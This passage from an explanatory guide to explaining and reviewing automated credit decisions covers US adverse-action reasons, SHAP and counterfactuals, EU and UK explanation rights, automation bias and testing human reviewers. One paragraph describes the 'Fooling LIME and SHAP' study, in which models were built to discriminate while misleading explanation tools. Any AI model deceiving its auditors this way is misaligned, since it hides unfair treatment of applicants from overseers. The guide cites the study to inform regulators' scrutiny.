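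Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) says the withdrawal may not be final because the CFPB is still reviewing its guidance. According to a National Consumer Law Center summary, the CFPB did not question the content or conclusions of any of the documents in its official notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025).

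The withdrawal left lenders' duties in place, because the circulars had never created duties of their own. They told the CFPB's staff and other enforcement agencies how the CFPB read the law. The Act still requires specific reasons, with no exception for complicated models, and the official commentary still requires those reasons to be accurate. The warning about checklists also still applies, because the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* provides that a lender does not comply "by simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". The amendments to Regulation B that took effect in July 2026 do not seem to have changed these requirements. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three changes, and none of them concerns these notices.

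The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, argues that the reasoning in such guidance still holds after the guidance is withdrawn (NCLC, 2025). That is right for the 2022 circular, which mostly restated the Act, but the argument is weaker for the examples in the 2023 circular. Whether "purchasing history" is a specific enough reason is a matter of judgement, and a lender can now argue that it is without contradicting the CFPB's current guidance.

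Enforcement has probably changed more than the law. Lenders that send vague notices have less reason to expect a challenge from the CFPB, but other federal regulators, state attorneys general and applicants can still bring one. Some states are also adding their own duties. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that Colorado adopted rules on 19 November requiring companies to send disclosures within 30 days of an adverse decision that automated technology materially influenced. Lenders can use their federal notices to comply if those notices also meet the state's requirements. The underlying law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a federal court has temporarily restricted its enforcement.

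### Computing reasons from a points score

A lender that wants to give accurate reasons still has to choose how to compute them. Suppose a lender adds up points for three factors and approves anyone with at least 70. An applicant gets 55. The table compares her points with the maximum and with the averages for two groups.

| | Applicant | Maximum | Average, all applicants | Average, applicants just above the cutoff |
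|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit utilisation | 20 | 60 | 30 | 28 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 50 | 45 | 32 |
| Recent inquiries | 10 | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 55 | 130 | 87 | 72 |

The main reason for a credit denial can depend on the baseline used, even when the applicant's record and score stay the same. For example, an applicant might be 40 points below the maximum on utilisation (the share of her credit limits that she is using), 25 on history and 10 on inquiries, which makes utilisation the main reason. Compared with the average for all applicants, she is 10 points short on utilisation, 20 on history and 2 on inquiries, so history is the main reason.

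The CFPB's commentary names two acceptable methods. One compares the applicant with the average for all applicants, and the other with the average for people whose total was at or slightly above the cutoff. These methods can also rank the factors differently. Compared with the near-cutoff average, this applicant is 8 points short on utilisation, 7 on history and 2 on inquiries, so utilisation ranks narrowly first. A lender may use distance from the maximum instead only if the results are substantially similar to those of a named method. Here it gives the same order as the near-cutoff average, but the lender would have to check that the results match across many refusals.

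A lender that uses three factors can list them all, and the order matters little, but if it uses 20 and has room to list four, the method of choosing them determines which ones the applicant never learns about. Comparing her with people just above the cutoff seems the most useful method, since it shows what separated her from someone who got the loan. Comparing her with the average for all applicants may tell her little about her own refusal, because that average includes people with decades of credit history who passed easily.

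The lender's decision record should include the choice of method. Ruth Keller, the model owner in the invented record, should be able to explain which comparison group the notices use.

### Reasons from models that do not add up points

Many machine-learned models do not assign separate points to each factor, because the effect of one factor depends on others. High utilisation may raise the predicted risk only slightly for someone with a long record of repayment, but a great deal for someone without one. Analysts often divide the result between such factors using Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted them for models in 2017 in a method called SHAP.

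Suppose the applicant from the decision record, whose chance of default was 18%, has high utilisation and a short history. Suppose also that the model gives a 5% chance for a typical customer with neither problem, 8% for someone with high utilisation alone and 7% for someone with a short history alone. Together, the two problems raise her estimate by 13 percentage points, although high utilisation alone would add only three points and a short history alone only two.

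The analyst starts from the typical customer and changes one fact at a time, in every possible order. If utilisation changes first, it adds 3 points (from 5 to 8). If it changes second, it adds 11 (from 7 to 18). Its Shapley value is the average:

½ × [(8 − 5) + (18 − 7)] = 7 points.

For the short history, the same calculation gives

½ × [(7 − 5) + (18 − 8)] = 6 points.

The two values add up to the 13 points the analyst set out to explain, which is a large part of the method's appeal. The notice would list utilisation first. Ten factors can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so for many types of model the software samples some of the orders and estimates the rest.

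As with the points score, the reasons depend on whom she is compared with. If the analyst compares her with a customer who also has a short history but low utilisation, whom the model puts at 7%, the whole difference of 11 percentage points comes from utilisation, and the notice leaves out history. If the comparison is with someone who has high utilisation and a long history, at 8%, all 10 percentage points come from history. In practice, analysts usually compare applicants with a sample of past customers, and a different sample can change the reasons. Bauer and colleagues point out that a lender could, deliberately or by accident, choose a sample that makes a sensitive factor look less important than it is.

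Shapley values also become hard to interpret when inputs are correlated. If a model uses both the utilisation rate and the total card balance, the method may split the effect of heavy borrowing between them. If each gets 6 points, both rank below a short credit history with 8, even though heavy borrowing accounts for 12 points in total. Combining related inputs before ranking them avoids this, but somebody has to decide which inputs belong together.

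A more serious problem comes from how the software handles facts that it has not yet changed. One approach fills them in from other customers regardless of whether the combination makes sense, so the model may have to score someone with a $9,000 card balance and no utilisation. Another approach keeps the combinations realistic but can blame a fact that the model never used. Suppose a model gives everyone with high utilisation a 25% chance of default and everyone else 5%, and ignores how many cards they have. Half the comparison group has high utilisation, so the average estimate is 15%. Among people with many cards, 90% have high utilisation, so knowing only that an applicant has many cards raises her expected estimate to 23%. For an applicant with many cards and high utilisation, the realistic approach assigns 4 of the 10 points above average to the number of cards:

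½ × [(23 − 15) + (25 − 25)] = 4 points.

If a credit score doesn't use the applicant's number of cards, a denial notice that lists "number of cards" breaks the rule that reasons must relate only to factors in the score, even though the reason would look plausible.

### How stable the reasons are

The reasons computed for a credit denial can change even when the customer's details stay the same. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that popular explanation methods often differed on which facts mattered most, and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. In *Evaluating the Stability of Model Explanations in Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Credit Scoring*, Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025) used four public credit datasets to compare conventional models with models trained to weigh each mistake by its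 financial cost. Lenders might prefer the cost-sensitive models because they earn more. But their rankings of factors were significantly less stable, especially when defaults were rare, as they are in most loan books.

*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (Lin and Wang, 2025) found that in models of credit card default, the consistency of SHAP's results depended on how important a variable was. The fourth reason on a denial notice may therefore be less reliable than the first.

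A reason for a denial can be accurate even if retraining the model would change it. Two models trained on slightly different samples may use the same facts differently, and the lender only has to explain the one it used. But if retraining on equally good data would give many applicants a different main reason, the lender should not present the current one as a firm finding about them. To check this, a validator such as Beth Okafor at Amira's bank could retrain the model 20 times, recompute the reasons for the same 1,000 refusals and report how often the main reason changes.

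A lender could also conceal its real reasons deliberately. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated against real people but not in the artificial cases that explanation tools create, so the tools often attributed the models' decisions to harmless factors. This shows that a regulator can't rely on a lender's explanation software alone, though not that lenders' reasons are commonly false, since the models were deliberately built to fool the tools.

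### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. For the applicant at 18%, lower utilisation would have cut the estimate to 7% and a longer history to 8%, both below the lender's cutoff of 16.7%. The first change is much more useful to her because she can pay down a card within months.

Bauer and colleagues describe DiCE, a widely used tool that searches for several small changes that would each reverse a decision. In their example, an applicant named Bob scores 640 and needs more than 700. He could get there by raising his income from 40,000 to 60,000, by cutting his utilisation from 85% to 30%, or by having both fewer new accounts and a longer history. Many such lists are possible, so the lender has to choose which one to show him. It could stress changes that make the refusal look like his responsibility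 and leave out one that would expose an unlawful factor.

A counterfactual can also go out of date. The bank might replace the model or lower its cutoff while Bob spends a year reducing his utilisation. It can reduce this problem by telling him how long the advice holds, or by promising to reconsider him under the same cutoff if he meets the condition within, say, six months.

An American lender should give a counterfactual in addition to the principal reasons for a denial, not instead of them, because the easiest change for an applicant to make may involve a factor that contributed little to the decision. If an old default was the main reason, the notice has to include it, even though the applicant can only wait for it to drop off her credit file.

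### The right to an explanation in Europe

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this included an explanation of an individual decision. The GDPR's preamble mentions a right to such an explanation, but the preamble is not binding, and the article on automated decisions omits that right.

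The Court of Justice settled much of the argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), its February 2025 judgment on the Austrian mobile phone customer. Dun & Bradstreet had since given her a score indicating very good credit. According to Bauer and colleagues, the Court held that she was entitled to concise, intelligible and relevant information about the procedure and principles by which the company had used her data to reach its result. A complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested that the company might meet the requirement by telling her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, which resembles a counterfactual.

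The judgment also requires a company that claims trade secrecy to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. This leaves the decision to a body with no stake in secrecy. But the process is slow, and a customer who needs a loan this month may not find it worth the trouble.

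Bauer and colleagues report that a German court, the Regional Court of Bayreuth, required more detail in 2025. It ordered a credit bureau to disclose how much weight each piece of data had in a person's score and what the score would have been without it. The order is clear, but the resulting figures can mislead when facts interact. For the applicant at 18%, replacing her high utilisation with a typical level lowers the estimate by 11 points, and replacing her short history lowers it by 10. These add up to 21 points, but the gap between her and the typical customer is only 13, so the bureau would have to warn her not to add them.

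Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives another right to people significantly affected by a decision that relies on a high-risk AI system, a category that covers most credit scoring of individuals. They can obtain from the deployer, usually the lender in credit cases, "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it may be most useful in cases the GDPR does not cover, such as a decision in which an employee played too large a part for it to count as automated. (The Court's SCHUFA judgment of 2023 had already widened the definition of automated decisions to include some bureau scores.) The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, specifically lets borrowers ask the lender for a clear explanation of an automated assessment of their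 creditworthiness, including its logic and risks.

European customers generally have to ask for these explanations, but they can ask how the system reached its result. American lenders must at least tell every refused applicant that she can have reasons, though a lender may give those reasons in four short phrases.

Amira lives in the UK, where judges may consider the Court's judgment but are not bound by it. In *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*, Lui, Lamb and Durodola (2025) argue that Parliament should create a statutory right to explanation that includes access to a bank's criteria and their weights. Their surveys found public demand for such a right, which is unsurprising because respondents did not have to weigh it against any drawbacks. Amira would also learn less from the weights alone than she might hope. Lui and colleagues cite a breakdown of the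 FICO score in which repayment history counts for 35% and amounts owed for 30%. These percentages describe the score in general, and someone with a perfect repayment record could still have been refused because of a smaller factor.

### How inadequate reasons show up

Generic reasons are the easiest failure to spot. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), a federal appeals court criticised the phrase "credit references are insufficient" as misleading or at best too vague. A compliance officer can look for similar phrases by counting how often each reason appears in a lender's notices. If a model uses 60 facts and two phrases account for 80% of its notices, the list of reasons is probably too coarse. Notices that say "application incomplete" are also worth checking, because the CFPB does not allow a lender to give that reason when it had enough information to decide.

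Reasons that do not match the decision are harder to detect because they can look sensible. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) discusses a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a strong credit score and enough income. The bank doubted that his income would continue and asked whether it could cite "insufficient income". The answer was no, because his current income was sufficient. The journal also advised against citing "immigration status" if that was not the actual reason, and suggested wording about the continuation or stability of income. The applicant could respond to that reason, perhaps with a longer employment contract, whereas "insufficient income" might lead him to look for a second job.

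To check whether denial notices give the real reasons, a validator can replace the stated factor with a typical value and run the model again. If the estimate barely changes for many refused applicants, the notices may be wrong. However, this test can miss a factor when another is enough to produce the same estimate. Suppose either a recent default or a court judgment is enough to produce an estimate of 18%. For an applicant with both, changing only one leaves the estimate at 18%, so neither appears to matter. The validator should therefore also change related facts together. She should also check the list of available reasons for gaps like the one alleged at Earnest.

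Some reasons are accurate, but applicants can't act on them. An applicant can't lengthen her credit history except by waiting, and she may not be able to replace an old car until she gets the loan. The lender must still disclose these reasons if they were among the principal ones. It can add a separate line about something she could change, and check later whether the advice worked. If 200 people reduce their credit utilisation after a refusal and reapply, and the lender refuses 170 of them again, the notices are giving applicants the wrong goal.

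### Explaining complex models or using simpler ones

A lender can test a fixed model on hypothetical applicants, even though nobody can follow its thousands of small calculations as they could follow a scorecard. This partly answers the objection from some lenders and engineers that the most accurate models can't be explained, and that requiring reasons would force lenders to use worse ones. Reducing the test results to four phrases for a denial notice without distorting them is still difficult.

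In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation of a complex model can't be fully faithful to it, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She wants important decisions to use models simple enough to read directly, and she disputes that this lowers accuracy much. When FICO ran a competition in 2018 to explain complex models of home-equity borrowers, her team submitted a readable model instead. Rudin and Joanna Radin later wrote that the difference in accuracy between readable models and the best complex ones was only about 1%.

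That competition used about two dozen tidy variables from credit files. A lender that analyses thousands of bank transactions might lose more accuracy by using a simple model. Bauer and colleagues note that complex models may recognise good borrowers among young people, migrants and others with short credit files, whom simple models tend to group with riskier applicants. For these borrowers, getting the loan is worth more than a clear letter of refusal. But the applicants who benefit are approved and need no notice, so the less reliable reasons go to those the complex model refuses.

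A simple model also solves only part of the problem. It removes doubt about how the model works, but someone still has to decide which comparison group to use and what to tell the applicant. The three-factor score above is very easy to read, yet the main reasons it produced still depended on the comparison group.

Lenders can also use models that are more complex than a scorecard but not opaque. Developers can restrict a machine-learned model so that, for example, another missed payment never improves an applicant's score, or so that only a few named pairs of facts can interact. A sensible procedure would be to build the best readable model first. Anyone proposing a more complex one should then have to show, on applications not used to build it, how much it adds to profit and how many more creditworthy people it approves. They should also have to show that its reasons pass the tests for stability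 and accuracy.

If the reasons fail those tests, an American lender should not use the complex model to refuse anyone, however accurate it is, because the Act makes no exception for complex models. The lender could still use it to approve some applicants the simple model would refuse. An applicant refused by both models would then get reasons from the simple one, but she could fairly ask why the complex model had not changed the result, and the lender would again have to explain the complex model.

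## Designing human review that can change the outcome

Suppose Amira learns that a lender refused her mainly because she had lived at her address for only four months, when she has lived there for four years. The reason accurately describes what the model did, but it helps her only if somebody can check her tenancy agreement and change the result. Human review means that a person who can change the outcome examines the model's output. A branch adviser who only reads her the refusal is not reviewing it, and an underwriter who has the power to reverse it but no time to open the file is not reviewing it in any useful sense.

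### What the law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows, the Court of Justice treats this as a prohibition in principle, so customers do not have to invoke it. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the customer's explicit consent. A lender that relies on contract or consent must let customers obtain human intervention, express their views and contest the decision.

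Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a lender cannot avoid the prohibition just by having an employee approve each result. The employee's involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

National Law Review reports that the Court of Justice of the European Union treated producing a credit score as itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. The case was *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after Germany's main credit bureau. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts that a lender had refused a consumer because of a SCHUFA score, and the consumer wanted to know the logic behind it. The Court rejected SCHUFA's argument that it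 only supplied a number and that any harm came from the lender's independent decision.

The Court did not say how strongly a lender must draw on the score for the ruling to apply. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time, so a lender that treats the score as one consideration among several may fall outside the ruling. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) interprets the judgment as also covering an employee who accepts a system's recommendation without further thought. This reading is consistent with the 2018 guidelines, but it extends a ruling about a score that one company sold to another.

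The EU has considered relaxing Article 22 but has not done so. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would let a lender treat automation as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made the decision. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objects that a company could then justify automation by designing its service to depend on it. Domínguez de Olazábal works at EDRi, a digital rights network whose *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a draft by national governments that appeared to drop the change.

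Those governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists GDPR amendments, but none concerns Article 22. Negotiations still could not begin on 24 November because the European Parliament had not adopted its position, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The existing Article 22 therefore remains in force.

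The EU's AI Act adds oversight duties for high-risk systems, including most credit scoring. Article 14 requires a system's supplier to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires the lender using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

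These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but for credit scoring they now apply from 2 December 2027. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* reports that the Council and Parliament both favoured the later date. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the EU adopted the AI part of the package on 29 June 2026.

The UK has gone further in relaxing its rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the UK version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Sargeant's *Mind the Gap* explains that the Act repeals the general prohibition and keeps the strongest protections for decisions that use special category data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A bank can automate other refusals by default, but it must tell the customer about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

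These safeguards apply to decisions with "no meaningful human involvement", a phrase the Act leaves largely undefined. Sargeant fears that firms will add token reviewers to avoid the safeguards. Firms do have an incentive to do this, but it may be weaker than under the old law, because a bank that admits to automating a decision now usually faces a few procedural duties instead of a prohibition. Amira could still be worse off with a token reviewer than with none, because if a court accepted one minute of an underwriter's time as meaningful involvement, she would lose her statutory right to ask for a proper review.

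### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Lawmakers worry most about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In "Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?" (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a reliable but imperfect computer aid. These students missed events that the aid failed to report, followed its wrong instructions even when accurate instruments contradicted them, and did worse than students without the aid.

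In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his description of the policies as resting on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green wanted public agencies to show evidence that a form of oversight works before relying on it, and a bank could apply the same standard to review by its underwriters.

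Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed more than 100 experiments and found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks. Combinations tended to do worse when the AI was more accurate than the person, and better when the person was more accurate. A combination that does worse than the AI alone can still beat the person alone. But if a credit model predicts default better than an underwriter does, asking her to predict it again may make the decisions worse.

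The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest experiment on lending and hiring, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. Each received 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30. An investment turned this into 300 units, and the applicant chose how much to repay. Applicants also did a timed arithmetic task. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well at repayment and at arithmetic. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and a "fair" version left them out.

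In 2023, 1,411 professionals, about half from banking and half from human resources, each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of these applicants. Their pay depended on how one of the people they chose had performed. About a third had no AI, a third had recommendations from the fair version, and a third had them from the generic one. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

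Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, but they followed even clear recommendations only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The researchers therefore reported algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The AI still affected who was chosen. Participants somewhat favoured women without it, showed no gender preference with the fair version, and favoured men with the generic one. Despite the warning, they were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and their own preferences still influenced their choices.

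This is good evidence that adding a professional does not reliably remove a model's bias. It is weaker evidence about how often underwriters override credit models, because participants chose between strangers in an online game for a few euros, with no manager, loan file or feedback.

Lending staff can have information that a model lacks. For the full study behind the traffic-light system that HIIG described, Züger and colleagues held a roundtable with 13 experts on German consumer lending and interviewed 19, ten of them from lending institutions. One adviser recalled a couple in which the man had accepted a severance payment shortly before retiring. The payment would easily cover the ten months until his pension started, but the system recorded him as having no income. Another adviser described a less helpful use of experience, in which colleagues turned down a business customer because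 the bank had once had a default in the same sector. The interviews show how review can help or harm an applicant, but not how often it does either.

A field experiment gives more direct support for discretion. In "Machine + Man" (2020), Anna Costello, Andrea Down and Mihir Mehta randomly gave some lenders on a credit platform more scope to adjust an AI-based model's recommendations, and found that discretion improved lending outcomes. These were real lenders with money at stake. They may also have had information about their borrowers that wasn't in the model, so the experiment doesn't show that an underwriter who sees only the model's inputs would do as well.

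Together, the studies suggest that reviewers are most useful when they look for wrong or missing facts, and least useful when they re-estimate the same risk from the same data.

### The moral crumple zone

Suppose Amira's bank responds to a regulator's question by having an underwriter, Priya Shah, approve every refusal. She gets 400 cases in a seven-hour shift, which gives her 63 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. If she needs 15 seconds to open a file and 10 to record her decision, she has 38 seconds to read the application, the credit report and any documents. With so little time, she will confirm nearly every refusal, regardless of her training.

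Suppose that, as in the earlier example, nobody notices for six weeks that a new version of the bureau's score overstates everyone's risk. The bank's records will show that Shah reviewed every refusal. An executive under pressure could truthfully say that a qualified person had approved each one, and that she should have caught the problem.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her 2019 article "Moral Crumple Zones", Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected,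 leaving pilots with little recent practice at flying by hand at that height in control. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that focusing on pilot error hides how automation helped create the situation.

The pilots at least had full control once the autopilot disconnected, whereas Shah has formal control over 400 decisions and practical control over very few. Züger and colleagues apply something like Davies's rule when they argue that reviewers should not take on liability without the means to influence the outcome. A bank can use the rule before anything goes wrong by asking what Shah could have done about a typical bad refusal. If she could only have confirmed it faster or slower, the manager who set the workload is responsible.

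### Choosing which cases to send

The bank first has to decide which mistakes the reviewer should catch. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for planning human oversight, starts by describing the task, its risks, the outcomes that matter and the system's inputs, outputs and degree of autonomy. In its example, software scores recorded job interviews, and one stated risk is that it rates applicants below their actual suitability. For car loans, the bank might ask Shah to look for "refusals based on wrong, outdated or missing facts", because "check the model" is too vague for Shah to know where to look.

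If a proper review takes 20 minutes, Shah can do 21 a day, and reviewing all 400 refusals would take about 19 underwriters. Few banks would pay for that, so somebody has to choose which refusals to review.

Lenders usually send a reviewer the cases in a band around the cutoff, such as the yellow light at German banks or the 10% to 12% range at Amira's bank. Züger and colleagues recommend letting a system pass uncertain cases to a person, and this works well if the reviewer can find out something new. But at the cutoff, the bank expects to make about the same from lending as from refusing, so a second opinion based on the same data adds little. With no income in the data, a model would probably put the retiring man with the severance payment well inside the red zone, and a rule that sends only yellow cases to a reviewer would miss him.

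The bank should therefore also send cases to a human reviewer when the recorded facts conflict, such as when a stated salary does not match the payments into the applicant's account. It should give applicants space to describe circumstances the form does not cover, since Züger and colleagues heard that online forms often have no free-text field. Anyone who contests a refusal with new evidence should also get a human review.

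Finally, Shah should examine a few clear refusals chosen at random. At four a day, she would cover about 1,000 in a year of 250 working days. These cases are the bank's best chance of finding a kind of mistake it did not expect.

### What the reviewer sees first

A reviewer who first sees "REFUSE: 13%" in red may spend her time looking for reasons to agree. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested ways to prevent this in "To Trust or to Think", an experiment in which 199 people made decisions about meals with help from a simulated AI. Making participants think before accepting the AI's suggestion, for example by having them decide for themselves first, reduced overreliance more than adding explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so a bank that chooses its review screen based on underwriters' preferences may end up with one that does less to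 prevent overreliance.

A sensible first screen for Amira's case would show her application, her documents and anything she has written, but no score. Shah would record whether the facts are correct and whether anything important is missing. The second screen would show the model's estimate, the cutoff and the main reasons.

If Shah finds a wrong fact, she should correct it and run the model again. Suppose changing four months to four years lowers Amira's estimate from 13% to 9.5%. The bank approves anyone below 10%, so Amira gets her loan, and Shah does not have to guess how much four years at an address should count. Shah needs to use her own judgement only for facts the model cannot take into account, such as the severance payment.

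Hiding the score is risky because a reviewer who has already committed to a view may ignore a model that is more accurate than she is. The Joint Research Centre's participants did this to their own detriment. Asking Shah to check facts first, instead of estimating Amira's chance of default, reduces the risk but probably does not remove it.

### Authority and protection

Shah needs the power to request documents, correct the data and approve the loan without asking Helen Marsh, who runs the car-loan business, or anyone else whose targets depend on the result. She also needs a way to report patterns. If she finds the same wrong address history in six files, Sunil Rao, the model owner, should hear about it that day, because many more files she has not seen probably contain the same error.

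A reviewer's formal authority to overrule a model means little if using it is bad for her career. Züger and colleagues found that bonuses, promotion criteria and a bank's attitude to mistakes can affect whether staff depart from a recommendation. If a reviewer approves someone the model would have refused and that person defaults, her name is on the loan, whereas if she confirms the refusal of someone who would have repaid, nobody will ever learn of the mistake.

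A bank can correct for this by judging overrides in groups. Suppose Shah approves 50 applicants whom the model would have refused, and five of them default. The bank makes £40,500 on the 45 repaid loans, at £900 each, and loses £33,000 on the five defaults, at £6,600 each, for a profit of £7,500. A manager who investigates each default separately will question her about five apparent mistakes and never mention the other 45 customers. A better rule is that a reviewer doesn't have to defend a single bad result if she recorded a reason based on evidence available at the time.

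Banks should examine overrides even when they protect the reviewers who make them. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the full report on the Joint Research Centre's experiment, recommends guidance on when to override, a way for reviewers to justify their overrides, and access to data on their own performance and biases. Volunteers interviewed after the experiment asked for clearer guidance and for feedback on whether decisions turned out to be correct. They also tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, so a bank can't assume that reviewers will challenge a profitable rule they find unfair. Compliance staff should compare overrides across groups of applicants, just as they would compare the model's approvals.

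### Testing whether the review works

Banks often report an override rate as evidence that human review is real. A rate of zero is suspicious, but a higher one proves nothing by itself. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a reviewer makes 30 overrides, of which 15 are right. She corrects 15 of the 50 errors, leaving 35. Her 15 mistaken overrides turn correct outputs into errors, so the total is 50 again. In general, if *E* is the number of wrong outputs, *r* the number of right overrides and *w* the number of wrong ones, the errors that remain are

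*E* − *r* + *w*.

Review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. The table compares this reviewer, A, with two others. The last column assumes that every override turns a refusal into a car loan, and that the borrower repays if the override was right and defaults if it was wrong.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Errors remaining | Effect on profit |
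|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | £0 |
| A | 30 | 15 | 15 | 50 | −£85,500 |
| B | 30 | 27 | 3 | 26 | +£4,500 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 0 | 40 | +£9,000 |

Reviewers A and B have the same override rate, but only B reduces errors. C overrides a third as often as A and does better on both accuracy and profit. Overrides must be right much more often to increase profit than to improve accuracy, because one default costs the bank as much as it earns from more than seven good loans. They must be right at least 88% of the time to break even, which is equivalent to the bank's 12% cutoff. This helps explain why lenders distrust discretion, but it doesn't justify upholding a refusal based on a false fact or an unlawful reason, even when that is more profitable.

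In practice, a bank does not know which 50 outputs are wrong, and it has no repayment records for the loans it refused. It can still test whether Shah catches wrong outputs by planting errors. The validation team copies past applications, changes a fact in each and runs the model on the altered version. A monthly income of £2,800 becomes £280, or a bankruptcy belonging to someone with a similar name appears in the file. The copies go into Shah's queue among the real cases, and the software stops her decisions on them from reaching any customer. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray pictures of passengers' bags.

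Suppose the team plants 40 errors and the reviewer catches 12, or 30%. Reviewer A has the same detection rate, since she corrects 15 of 50 errors, but her override rate did not reveal it. The team also needs files it has carefully confirmed to be correct, to measure how often she changes a correct result. Reviewer A does this in 15 of 950 files, or 1.6%. With only 40 planted errors, chance could move the 30% detection rate by about 14 percentage points either way, so one bad month is not a reason to discipline a reviewer.

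Planted errors may also help keep reviewers alert. In "Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches" (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading a loan file is a different task, but if 98 refusals in 100 are correct, Shah could easily stop expecting to find a wrong one.

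Staff should know that the tests exist and that the bank uses them mainly to judge the design of the review. If most reviewers miss the same planted error, the likely cause is the screen, the guidance or the workload.

Unfair outputs are harder to plant than factual errors because people disagree about which result is fair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, argues that this uncertainty makes it difficult to show that automation bias has distorted a human decision, and that expert testimony is the only viable proof for now. A bank can gather some evidence itself by giving the same files to two randomly chosen groups of underwriters and showing the model's recommendations to only one group. If underwriters refuse 20% of the applicants on their own and 55% when the model recommends refusal, the recommendation has raised refusals by 35 percentage points. This comparison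 measures the model's influence even when people disagree about the right answer. The bank still has to decide whether that influence is excessive, which depends on how good the model's recommendations are.

If Shah still catches only 30% of planted errors after the bank improves her screen and gives her 20 minutes a case, the bank should stop presenting her review as its main protection for applicants. Rao would protect them better by making the software reject impossible incomes before the model scores an application. Shah could then spend her time on applicants whose circumstances don't fit the form.

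## Handling fraud and money-laundering flags and frozen accounts

The investigator who handles Rosa's case has fewer options than Priya Shah, who can ask an applicant for a tenancy agreement, correct the file and run the credit model again. By the time he opens the case, the software has frozen the bakery's account and wages are due the next day. The law may also forbid him to tell Rosa everything the bank has done. A customer who doesn't know what the bank suspects can't easily show that the bank is wrong, so the bank has to find more of its mistakes itself.

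### From a flag to a closed account

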